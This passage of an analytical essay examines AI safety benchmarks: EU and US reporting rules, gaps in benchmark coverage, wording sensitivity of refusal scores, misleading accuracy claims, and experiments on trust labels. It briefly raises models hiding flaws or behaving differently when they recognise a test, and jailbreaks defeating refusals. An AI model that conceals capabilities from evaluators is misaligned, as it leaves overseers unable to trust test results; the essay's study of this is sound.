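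Developers set their own limits, which must be measurable, and they must leave a safety margin. Say a developer decides that a model scoring 60% on a test of weapons knowledge would need stronger safeguards. Its new model scores 52%, but the testers think better prompting could have added ten points. With a ten-point margin, the developer can't treat the model as safely below the limit and has to add the safeguards or show that the risk is acceptable for another reason.

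The Code also addresses selective reporting, at least in what developers disclose privately. They must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. They must also explain how they scored each test and supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from it. The AI Office can ask for more. This is the closest AI equivalent to the antidepressant trial files that drug companies give the FDA. But developers still judge which results are relevant, and they may leave out results on ordinary bias or abandoned variants.

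The public sees much less than regulators do. Developers publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. An official may therefore know about a poor result that a customer never hears of. Following the Code also isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, relies more on publication. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.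 The law sets no pass mark, and a developer can comply without publishing anything about bias or self-harm.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like California's, the act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks were relevant to a federal executive order on AI that has since been revoked. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

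### Accuracy without a number

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy but doesn't define that level. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't require developers to reach a particular score on one.

The missing definition matters because which system looks better can depend on the metric. For example, two programs might each screen 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified. Program A accepts 30 of the qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 10 others, so 97% of its decisions are correct. Program B accepts 48 of the qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 100 others, so 89.8% of its decisions are correct. Program A is more accurate by this measure, but it rejects 20 qualified applicants, while Program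 B rejects two.

Developers must state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. The European Commission's *Recital 74* urges them to avoid "misleading statements" when they do. The developer of program A could comply with the disclosure rule by printing "97% accurate", although an employer who saw both kinds of error might have preferred B.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI in July 2026, and it took effect on July 27. The law postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had argued for a delay because the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for writing the technical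 standards. Without the delay, companies would have had to show an appropriate level of accuracy before there was an agreed way to measure it.

### Do public benchmarks cover the right risks?

A score is useful evidence only if the test covers the risk in question. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined this for six benchmarks with 194,955 questions between them. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which of 22 capabilities and tendencies from the Code of Practice each question tested. One question could receive several labels. The last column here is calculated from their counts:

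| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Share labelled as testing hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 115,700 | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 2,500 | 74% |
| Big Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 36% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 7% |

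The study's best-known figure, that 61.6% of questions test hallucination, is an average of the percentages for each benchmark, so the 790 questions in TruthfulQA count as much as the 115,700 from MMLU. When all the questions are pooled, about 54% are labelled as testing hallucination.

The same study found no questions about three capabilities that could lead to a loss of control: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. It found only 31 on hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five on autonomy.

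These gaps are real, but they mostly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Four of the six test knowledge or reasoning, and no one would expect such tests to show whether a model evades its supervisors. Prandi and colleagues wanted to study the tests that developers commonly report, but they left out SecureBio, a source of tests on dangerous biology, even though their own survey of company documents lists it as used by both OpenAI and Anthropic. Including it would almost certainly have raised the count of 17.

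Other public tests cover some of the missing subjects. Vanschoren lists Meta's CyberSecEval for hacking and a "time horizon" measure from the nonprofit METR, based on the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by itself half the time. Vanschoren agrees that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, so the broader concern is justified even if the zeros apply only to these six benchmarks.

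The total of 194,955 questions is also misleading. MMLU's own test has only about 16,000 questions, but the study's MMLU figure of 115,700 matches the size of the full download, which adds nearly 100,000 training questions from other datasets. If Prandi and colleagues used that download, developers don't report scores on about half of the questions in the study. This would distort the overall totals more than the 61.6% average, in which MMLU is only one of six benchmarks.

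To check the language model's labels, the team compared them with those of human experts on 597 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If they agree 90% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The model reached 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, which is good overall agreement.

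Labels can agree well overall and still be wrong for a particular benchmark. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and gave exactly the same number a hallucination label. The benchmark consists of hard academic questions, so three quarters of them are unlikely to test for harmful behaviour. The expert sample included only 30 of its questions. A labelling error seems more likely than Prandi and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the benchmark is ahead of its time.

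The hallucination label is also very broad. About 83% of the questions that received it come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. But a model that gets a chemistry question wrong may, like a student, just not know the answer.

These errors probably don't affect the zeros, because the six benchmarks cover subjects where questions about evading oversight are unlikely. The study is therefore good evidence for its practical conclusion that a developer can't satisfy the Code with popular public benchmarks alone. It provides little information about the private or specialised tests that developers also run.

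### Can a score predict behaviour after release?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that better coverage wouldn't solve the problem, because a model's performance on a safety benchmark doesn't indicate how it will behave after release. They say that approving models on this basis will mean certifying unsafe ones.

A benchmark result is harder to generalize from than a crash test result. An engineer who sees a car withstand a crash at 100 km/h can expect it to withstand one at 60 km/h, because physics explains how speed affects the outcome. No comparable theory explains which features of a request make a language model refuse. A model might refuse a request but comply when the punctuation changes, and testers can't try every variation.

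One team took 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They wrote 20 versions of the instructions around each request, leaving the request unchanged, and gave every version to 11 models. Another model judged the 35,200 answers. Most models' safety scores varied by at least five percentage points between versions, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20.

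On 160 requests, five points equals eight answers, and the gap between the best and worst of 20 scores will always include some luck. But luck doesn't explain all the variation. When the team compared pairs of versions, a median of 24% differed significantly, compared with the 5% or so that chance alone would produce. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may be more consistent.

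The experiment shows that a safety score can be imprecise, but an imprecise score can still be informative. A model that refuses between 80% and 90% of requests, depending on the wording, is probably still safer than one that refuses 30% of the same requests. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that no benchmark can guarantee how a model will behave. Their stronger claim, that scores don't indicate real behaviour at all, would need data from real use, which their experiment doesn't include.

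Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's hacking exercise is better evidence for their concern, because Anthropic's earlier alignment results predicted that conduct poorly. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and testers wouldn't detect this no matter how many wordings they tried.

Few laws rely on benchmark scores alone, which is the main reply to Stanovsky and colleagues. They describe the EU AI Act as relying heavily on benchmarks, but they cite the 2021 proposal, which predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Code of Practice, developers must combine several kinds of test, allow for errors and keep monitoring the model after release. They must also update their report to the AI Office if new developments seriously undermine their tests. The objection applies much better to China's 90% pass mark, though that test is also one requirement among many.

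Combining several kinds of evidence helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a benchmark, a red team and a simulation each miss a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If the model hides the flaw whenever it recognises a test, all three could miss it as much as 30% of the time. Monitoring after release is less prone to this problem, but by then people may already have been harmed.

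Stanovsky and colleagues propose replacing benchmarks with two sets of rules based on how people use AI. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would require a human expert to stay involved, with audits of the system's real output. Lower-risk uses would need only warnings and other information for users. The proposal has the advantage of checking what systems do in practice. But a regulator would still have to measure whether the human experts catch mistakes, and a general-purpose model can serve both kinds of use. The paper puts summarisation tools in the lower-risk group, yet some hospitals have used one to summarise patients' conditions for doctors and nurses.

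### Punishing misleading claims

That tool came from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it used such figures in marketing, it would either explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor check them.

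A rate that low is very hard to prove. If reviewers check $n$ summaries and find no severe errors, statisticians can say with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below $3/n$. To support the advertised figure,

$$\frac{3}{n} \le \frac{1}{100{,}000}, \qquad n \ge 300{,}000$$

Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. The definition of "severe" matters even more. A company that counted only errors likely to kill a patient could report a tiny rate for a tool that often got medication doses slightly wrong. Requiring the company to publish its definition at least lets a hospital notice that the rate leaves out such errors.

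In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells face recognition software. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim that the software was free of racial and gender bias. The company had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC's complaint, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. IntelliVision agreed to an order that bars it from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

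The FTC could act against IntelliVision without a law requiring bias tests, because general consumer law required the company to have evidence for the result it advertised. A claim of no bias is especially hard to defend, since even a near-perfect score on BBQ can't prove it.

Both companies made absolute or nearly absolute claims that investigators could challenge directly. It is harder to challenge an accurate score that a developer has selectively reported. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That rule does not cover bias results, so a developer could run ten bias tests and advertise only the seven good results without violating it. American consumer law can treat an important omission as deceptive, so the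 FTC might still have a case, but only if someone told it about the other three results.

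## Do favourable safety results change public trust and beliefs about progress?

No published experiment appears to have measured how seeing a model's safety benchmark scores changes people's trust, so the direct effect is unknown. The nearest experiments test labels that certify an AI product as trustworthy. Some labels raised people's stated trust by several points out of 100, while others made no measurable difference.

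A favourable score can change public trust only if people see it, have some idea of what it measures and believe it. Even then, they may say they trust the model more without using it any differently.

### Seeing, understanding and believing a score

Most people probably never see a safety score. Developers put most of their safety results in long system cards and rarely feature them in announcements. Experiments on labels show the label to every participant, so they probably overstate its effect in ordinary life.

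People who do see a result may misunderstand it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people in Switzerland who had heard of AI but didn't work with it, and showed them the Digital Trust Label, a real label that companies can earn by passing an outside audit. The label's definition of "security" matched what 11 of the 12 had in mind. Its definition of "fair user interaction", which includes a ban on using people's data to charge them different prices, matched for only two. Readers could easily misread a fairness benchmark in the same way.

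Whether people believe a result seems to depend on who vouches for it. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which seals of approval generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood these seals the least. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar view from 16 people who mostly work with AI. One said that a label made choosing a model feel like shopping for a washing machine, and called it very consumer-friendly "if what it says is true".

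Most published safety scores come from the model's developer, whereas the Digital Trust Label requires an outside audit. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) cites earlier research in which people trusted AI from universities more than AI from private companies. A company's score for its own model may therefore persuade fewer people than an independent label.

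### Labels that raised trust, and labels that didn't

Scharowski and colleagues also surveyed 302 people, whose ages and genders matched those of the Swiss population. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as planning a route. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI, learned about the label, and then rated the same AI again, assuming it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 points for the high-stakes uses and 4.6 points for the low-stakes ones.

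These gains may be overestimates. Between the two ratings, the survey asked people whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, which hints at the expected answer. The survey also had no control group that rated the AI twice without hearing about a label, so some of the increase could have come from asking again.

Pfeuffer's label was closer to a safety score because it had three levels. In the experiment, 100 people from Germany and Austria looked at pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a green, yellow or red light to show how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Pfeuffer assigned the lights at random, so the products' appearance can't explain the results. People trusted products with better lights more, were keener to use them and said they would pay more for them. Their opinion of the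 brand didn't change, though each person had seen each brand with a label only once. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust.

However, every participant saw all three colours and an explanation of what they meant. Someone who has just rated a red fridge will find it natural to rate a green one higher. Developers also have little reason to advertise a red light, so the public would rarely see such a clear contrast.

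Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light. If buyers also treat a missing safety score as average, unravelling stops early, because a company with a red light does better by showing nothing. The participants had no reason to think that anyone had hidden a label, and people who buy AI products often don't either.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested a much stronger assurance and found no gain in trust. They asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. Each person got one of four advisers: an AI with no assurance, an AI certified by TÜV (a well-known German testing organisation), an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a human. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 for the AI with no assurance, 3.06 for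 the certified AI and 3.04 for the one with the proof.

With about 130 people in each group, the margin of error on the effect of certification is roughly 0.2 points either way. On a scale from 0 to 100, this puts the effect between a loss of about 8 points and a gain of about 3. That range excludes gains as large as those Scharowski and colleagues found, so the small sample doesn't explain the difference from the Swiss survey. The wording may have mattered more. The description of the certified adviser warned that certification didn't ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which a company would probably leave out of an advertisement.

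People did, however, feel they understood the adviser backed by a mathematical proof better than the one with no assurance (3.30 compared with 2.95), although few of them could have checked the proof. A precise safety score might also make people feel well informed when they have learned little.

Favourable words can also affect impressions that have little to do with safety. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a text about guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" didn't significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

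Any extra trust may not last once people use a product. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. It reports that certification raised trust from 3.19 to 3.53 before they used the system. Afterwards, the system's reliability affected trust most, and people felt more let down by an unreliable system if it had a certificate. Tausch and colleagues also found that news of an investment's success or failure affected trust far more than any assurance did.

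Users cannot easily judge rare dangers from experience, though, because most never encounter them. A misleading score for resistance to misuse could therefore influence users for much longer than a misleading accuracy score.

### Is there a tipping point?

Wischnewski and colleagues explained their result with a "trust tipping point", the level of trust above which a label no longer helps. For example, a certificate might determine whether someone orders from an unfamiliar shop's website, but it makes little difference to someone who already trusts their bank's website and has few doubts about it.

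The idea comes from research on websites. In *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024) report an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. Certificates made a website seem more trustworthy only if it started below a certain level of trustworthiness. Above that level, certificates didn't increase registrations either.

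In the Swiss survey, the label added more trust where people had less to begin with, which partly fits this idea. But the same pattern would appear without a tipping point, since someone who rates an AI at 95 out of 100 can go up by only five points. The experiment with financial advisers fits less well. Trust in the AI with no assurance was equivalent to about 54 out of 100, and certification didn't raise it, whereas trust in low-stakes uses in the Swiss survey started at 67 and still rose. A single tipping point can't explain both results, but the studies used different questions and products, so each product might have its own tipping point.

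A better test would give people different first impressions of the same chatbot. Researchers could tell one group that it had a long record without serious failures, tell a second nothing about its past, and tell a third that it had recently caused a scandal. Half of each group, chosen at random, would also see a favourable safety score. If Adam and colleagues are right, the score should raise trust most in the group told about the scandal and hardly at all in the group told about the good record. Fischer and colleagues describe a different version of the theory, in which labels work best for moderately trusted systems and do little at either extreme, so the score should raise trust most in the group told nothing.

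The same experiment could vary who published the score. If a score from a trusted institution had an effect in all three groups and the developer's own score had none in any of them, the source's credibility would explain the mixed results better than a tipping point would.

### Do people act on what they believe?

Tausch and colleagues ask in their title whether verification might be irrelevant to trust yet decisive for investment. Their study provides no good evidence that people's behaviour changed when their stated trust didn't. On average, people handed about €56,000 to the proven adviser and €51,700 to the one with no assurance, and differences like those among the three AI groups could easily arise by chance (p = 0.54). The medians were further apart, at €65,000 and €50,000. The money was an imaginary inheritance, and people may be more careful with a real one.

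Conversely, opinions can change more clearly than behaviour. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also said that such flattery harms relationships and well-being.

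The plain banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. An effect of 0.11 is small. It means the average person who saw the warning rated the chatbot lower than about 54% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warnings did not reliably change how strongly people believed they were in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

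The title overstates this last result. The warnings about flattery had estimated effects of 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations on the question of being in the right, both in the hoped-for direction and not far below the 0.11 for perceived objectivity. The margins of error include effects of up to 0.20, above the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. The warnings may have had a small influence that the study couldn't confirm.

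Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat a change in stated trust as a change in behaviour. Someone could read that a chatbot flatters people, trust it slightly less, and still feel justified after talking to it. Someone else could be impressed by a favourable safety score and keep using the chatbot exactly as before.

### More trust or better-placed trust?

Publishing safety results is useful if it helps people trust safe models more and unsafe ones less. If a label adds nine points of trust to every product that displays it, including unsafe ones, people will be more confident but no better at choosing safe products.

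In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score for each. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which represented AI that does well on benchmarks and badly in practice.

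The value of the scores depends on how many of the ten systems are bad, as this calculation from the experiment's settings shows:

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a correct answer from a random system | Chance of a correct answer from a random high-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time without AI. With six bad systems, using AI is therefore a good idea only if people have the scores. With nine bad systems, even a high-scoring system is usually a bad choice, because three of the four high scorers are bad.

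Showing people the scores didn't change how often they used AI, but it led them to avoid low-scoring systems at high rates. Their better choices were enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, from three to six out of ten. When nine of the ten were bad, people used the scores less effectively and benefited less. A survey of average trust could easily have missed the improvement, because people relied on AI as much as before.

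Another group of 30 people faced one good system and nine bad ones, and could see exactly which one was good. They still let it make only about 58% of their decisions, although it was right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by always using it. People with good information can therefore trust a system too little as well as too much.

Participants in the experiment had an easier task than AI customers do. They were told how often a bad system would have a high score, and they learned whether each decision was right as soon as they had made it. A buyer comparing two chatbots doesn't know what share of models with good safety scores are unsafe, and may never find out whether the choice was right. The experiment also used accuracy instead of safety.

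### Why trust surveys can't settle the question

Opinion polls that track trust in AI or AI companies can't isolate the effect of benchmark reports. If trust rises in a year when developers publish better scores, the scores could be the cause, or more people may have used a chatbot and liked it. If trust falls, a scandal or fear of losing jobs might have outweighed a gain from the scores.

A favourable safety result would probably change average public trust too little for a poll to detect. Suppose 5% of the public hears about the result, and it raises their trust by nine points out of 100, as the label did for high-stakes uses in the Swiss survey. Average trust across the population would then rise by less than half a point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about two points if their answers vary as much as they did in that survey.

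Pollsters also rightly distinguish between AI companies and AI products. A person might trust a chatbot to give accurate recipes but not trust its developer to admit to a security flaw. It would be a mistake to take a favourable benchmark score as evidence of the company's honesty, because the benchmark tests only the product.

Pollsters could measure the effect by adding an experiment to an ordinary survey. They would show one randomly chosen group a real announcement with its safety results, and another group the same announcement without them. A third group could see the favourable result next to a less favourable one from the same system card, such as Anthropic's self-harm results for single messages and for longer conversations. If the favourable result alone raised trust but the pair didn't, that would be direct evidence that selective reporting affects public trust.

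### Does AI seem to be getting safer?

People may also use benchmark results to judge how fast AI is improving, whether or not they trust any particular model. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft argue that limited technical performance on benchmarks is presented to the public as evidence of qualities such as "reasoning" or "safety". They think many prominent benchmarks mislead the public into believing that AI is becoming more human-like. They add that journalists pass the scores on, and they cite a Forbes story about GPT-4's result on the bar exam.

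They also point out that readers may not know who paid for a test. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, it advertised a strong result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had agreed with Epoch AI, which created it, to keep their partnership secret until the announcement.

Branford and Kraft don't measure public beliefs or sample news coverage, so their claim about public opinion is a hypothesis. Their examples also mostly concern capability. People can misunderstand what a benchmark measures and still be right that AI has become much more capable. Whether they have good reason to think it has become safer is a separate question, and safety scores could mislead them about it in several ways.

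Equal gains in a benchmark score don't represent equal progress. A model that goes from refusing 98% of harmful requests to refusing 99% has halved its failures. A model that goes from 40% to 60% on a harder test has cut its failures by only a third, yet its gain looks twenty times as large. If developers replace an old test with a harder one whenever scores approach 100%, the public will keep seeing large gains. The size of those gains is a poor measure of how quickly the danger is falling, even though the harder test may well be a better one.

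Choosing which tests to feature can make progress look steadier than it is. For example, a company whose models never become safer might run five safety tests on the new and old models at each release, using fresh questions, with each model equally likely to do better on any given test. If the results are independent, the chance that the new model does better on at least one test is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the company has about an 88% chance of being able to announce a safety improvement four times in a row. Many of these gains would not be statistically significant, but headlines seldom include the margin of error.

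News coverage could add to the impression if reporters rely on the company's announcement. Developers tend to publish results when they have a better model to sell, so stories about releases will often describe improvements, while a weakness that nobody fixed may not be reported. Researchers could check this by collecting news stories about many releases and recording whether each safety claim came from the company or an outsider, and whether the story mentioned any poor results.

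Even biased coverage might have little effect on beliefs, since people also read about lawsuits and accidents. Researchers could test this directly by asking people how often they think the newest models fail, for example when someone tries to jailbreak them, and comparing the answers with independent results. If people who had just seen a chart of rising safety scores underestimated the failure rate, and others didn't, the scores would have misled them.

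### Why have recorded incidents risen?

Recorded harm from AI has increased even as many safety scores have improved. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database listed 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. This rise alone does not show that the favourable scores were wrong.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the incident count can't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous per use without data on how much people used it. Incidents per use fell by about 22% if use doubled between the two years, but rose by about 20% if use grew by only 30%.

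The database also depends on what people notice and report. As AI becomes more familiar, victims may be more likely to recognise its part in a fraud, and journalists more likely to write about it. One entry may describe a minor embarrassment and another a death. The count also covers many kinds of AI, including systems unrelated to the chatbots whose safety scores developers publish.

The rise still matters because total harm can grow even while each use becomes safer. To find out whether a particular model had become safer, researchers would need to know how many serious incidents involved it and how many conversations or tasks it had handled, and they would need a consistent way of finding incidents each year. Developers have the usage figures and could publish them alongside their benchmark scores.

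## Which reporting rules make favourable results more credible?

A favourable safety score can mislead for several reasons, and no single reporting rule deals with all of them. Making developers publish every run would expose one that shows only its best result, but it wouldn't help if the test measured the wrong thing. The main proposals have also reached very different stages:

| Problem | Rule | Have AI developers tried it? |
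|---|---|---|
| Developers pick results after seeing them | Fix tests and thresholds in advance, then report every run | Many set thresholds, but none seems to register a full test plan |
| Reports leave out important details | Follow a checklist | Researchers have graded three developers' reports against one |
| Readers can't tell a weak model from strong safeguards | Report results with and without safeguards | Some have, for some models |
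| Capability gains look like safety gains | Publish each benchmark's correlation with capability | No, only proposed |
| Developers grade themselves | Bring in outside evaluators, or require a certificate | Embedded evaluators are on trial, and certificates based on real-world outcomes are only proposed |
| Developers train on the test | Keep some questions secret | Yes, on some benchmarks |

### Deciding in advance

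Under a registration rule, a developer would file a dated plan before testing a new model. The plan would name every benchmark, the scoring settings, the number of variants and the score at which the developer would add safeguards. After testing, the developer would have to publish a result for every planned test. If it advertised good results on seven bias tests, anyone could look up the plan and see that it had listed ten.

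The evidence that registration changes published results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 later trials (8%). All the later trials were publicly registered before publication, which required the researchers to declare their main outcome, while none of the earlier ones were.

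In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other measure of heart health. Without the register, the researchers might have presented that measure as the main outcome. If the two successful trials were not among these 12, researchers could have claimed a benefit in 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost the same share as before 2000.

Some other explanations for the fall in favourable results fit the data poorly. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so a shift towards comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which would make benefits harder to find, probably doesn't explain it. The fall is also just as steep without the trials that measured physical signs, such as the thickness of an artery wall, which were more common in the earlier period and may be easier to improve than survival. By a rough count of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list, 7 of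 the 14 earlier trials that measured deaths, heart attacks or similar events found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Researchers registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the early ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Drug companies may have had fewer effective new heart drugs to test, and better routine care may have left less room for a new drug to help. 18 of the 25 later trials had started before the register opened in 2000, so they must have been registered partway through.

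Rules that require developers to register a test plan in advance would be easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A heart trial takes years, but a developer can run most benchmarks in hours, look at the scores and then file a plan as if it hadn't seen them. An outside body could prevent this by supplying new questions only after the developer had filed.

### Filling in the details

STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological weapons abilities, is a checklist of what readers need to know to interpret a result, including, for example, how many questions a test has, how the developer graded the answers, how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and how well human experts do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this checklist with the reports on three models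 from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another 8. None met the other 7, even partly. For instance, no report included a sample question or stated what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. Each report alone did much worse than the three combined. On its best-documented test, o3's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Claude's 11 of 23 and Gemini's 5 of 19.

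The omissions could change a reader's view of the risk. OpenAI tested o3 and an older model, o1, on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no more dangerous than o1 in this respect. The test's creators later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not that the easier one might hide a difference.

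Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the other three. The virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts took the harder version of the test. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether it required Claude to recall facts or to plan.

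Some of the missing details would take only one line to add. The Canadian government guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends reporting a margin of error with almost every result. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that gets 87 right may be no better.

This comparison can't show that a checklist improves reporting, because the developers wrote all three reports before STREAM came out. Someone would have to grade newer reports to see whether the gaps had closed. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so other developers probably did worse. All three authors helped to write STREAM, though they asked the companies to point out mistakes. Like Reuel and colleagues' scale, the checklist measures how detailed a report is rather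 than how good the test was.

### With and without safeguards

If a model gives no useful answers about chemical weapons, it may know very little chemistry, or it may know a lot and refuse to share it. The risk is very different in the two cases, because a jailbreak can defeat a refusal but can't supply missing knowledge. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, therefore want developers to publish results from both before and after they add safety measures. They illustrated the idea with four models:

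| Model | Correct answers on a test of chemistry knowledge | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 scored much higher on knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would gain more. A reader who saw only the last column would miss this and might think the two models were equally safe. The knowledge scores alone don't show the large difference between o1 and GPT-4o.

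One rule is that developers report safety results for a model both with and without its safeguards. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had reported both results for o1, while Anthropic had reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions to estimate what each model knew, but a developer can test its own model without safeguards directly. OpenAI's report on o1 shows that developers can follow the rule, but nobody seems to have studied whether it leads to better decisions.

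### Allowing for capability

The natural rule against safetywashing (presenting capability gains as safety progress) is to publish how closely each safety benchmark correlates with general capability, as Ren and colleagues did for models from 2024. Readers would also need the slope of that relationship and the usual spread of scores to estimate how much of a gain is explained by capability.

Suppose that among earlier models, each extra point on a capability index was associated with 0.6 more points on a truthfulness test. A new model scores 10 points higher than the last one on capability and 9 points higher on truthfulness. Capability accounts for about 6 of those 9 points, leaving 3 that the developer could credit to its safety work. But if models typically score 4 points above or below the trend, those 3 points are within the usual variation.

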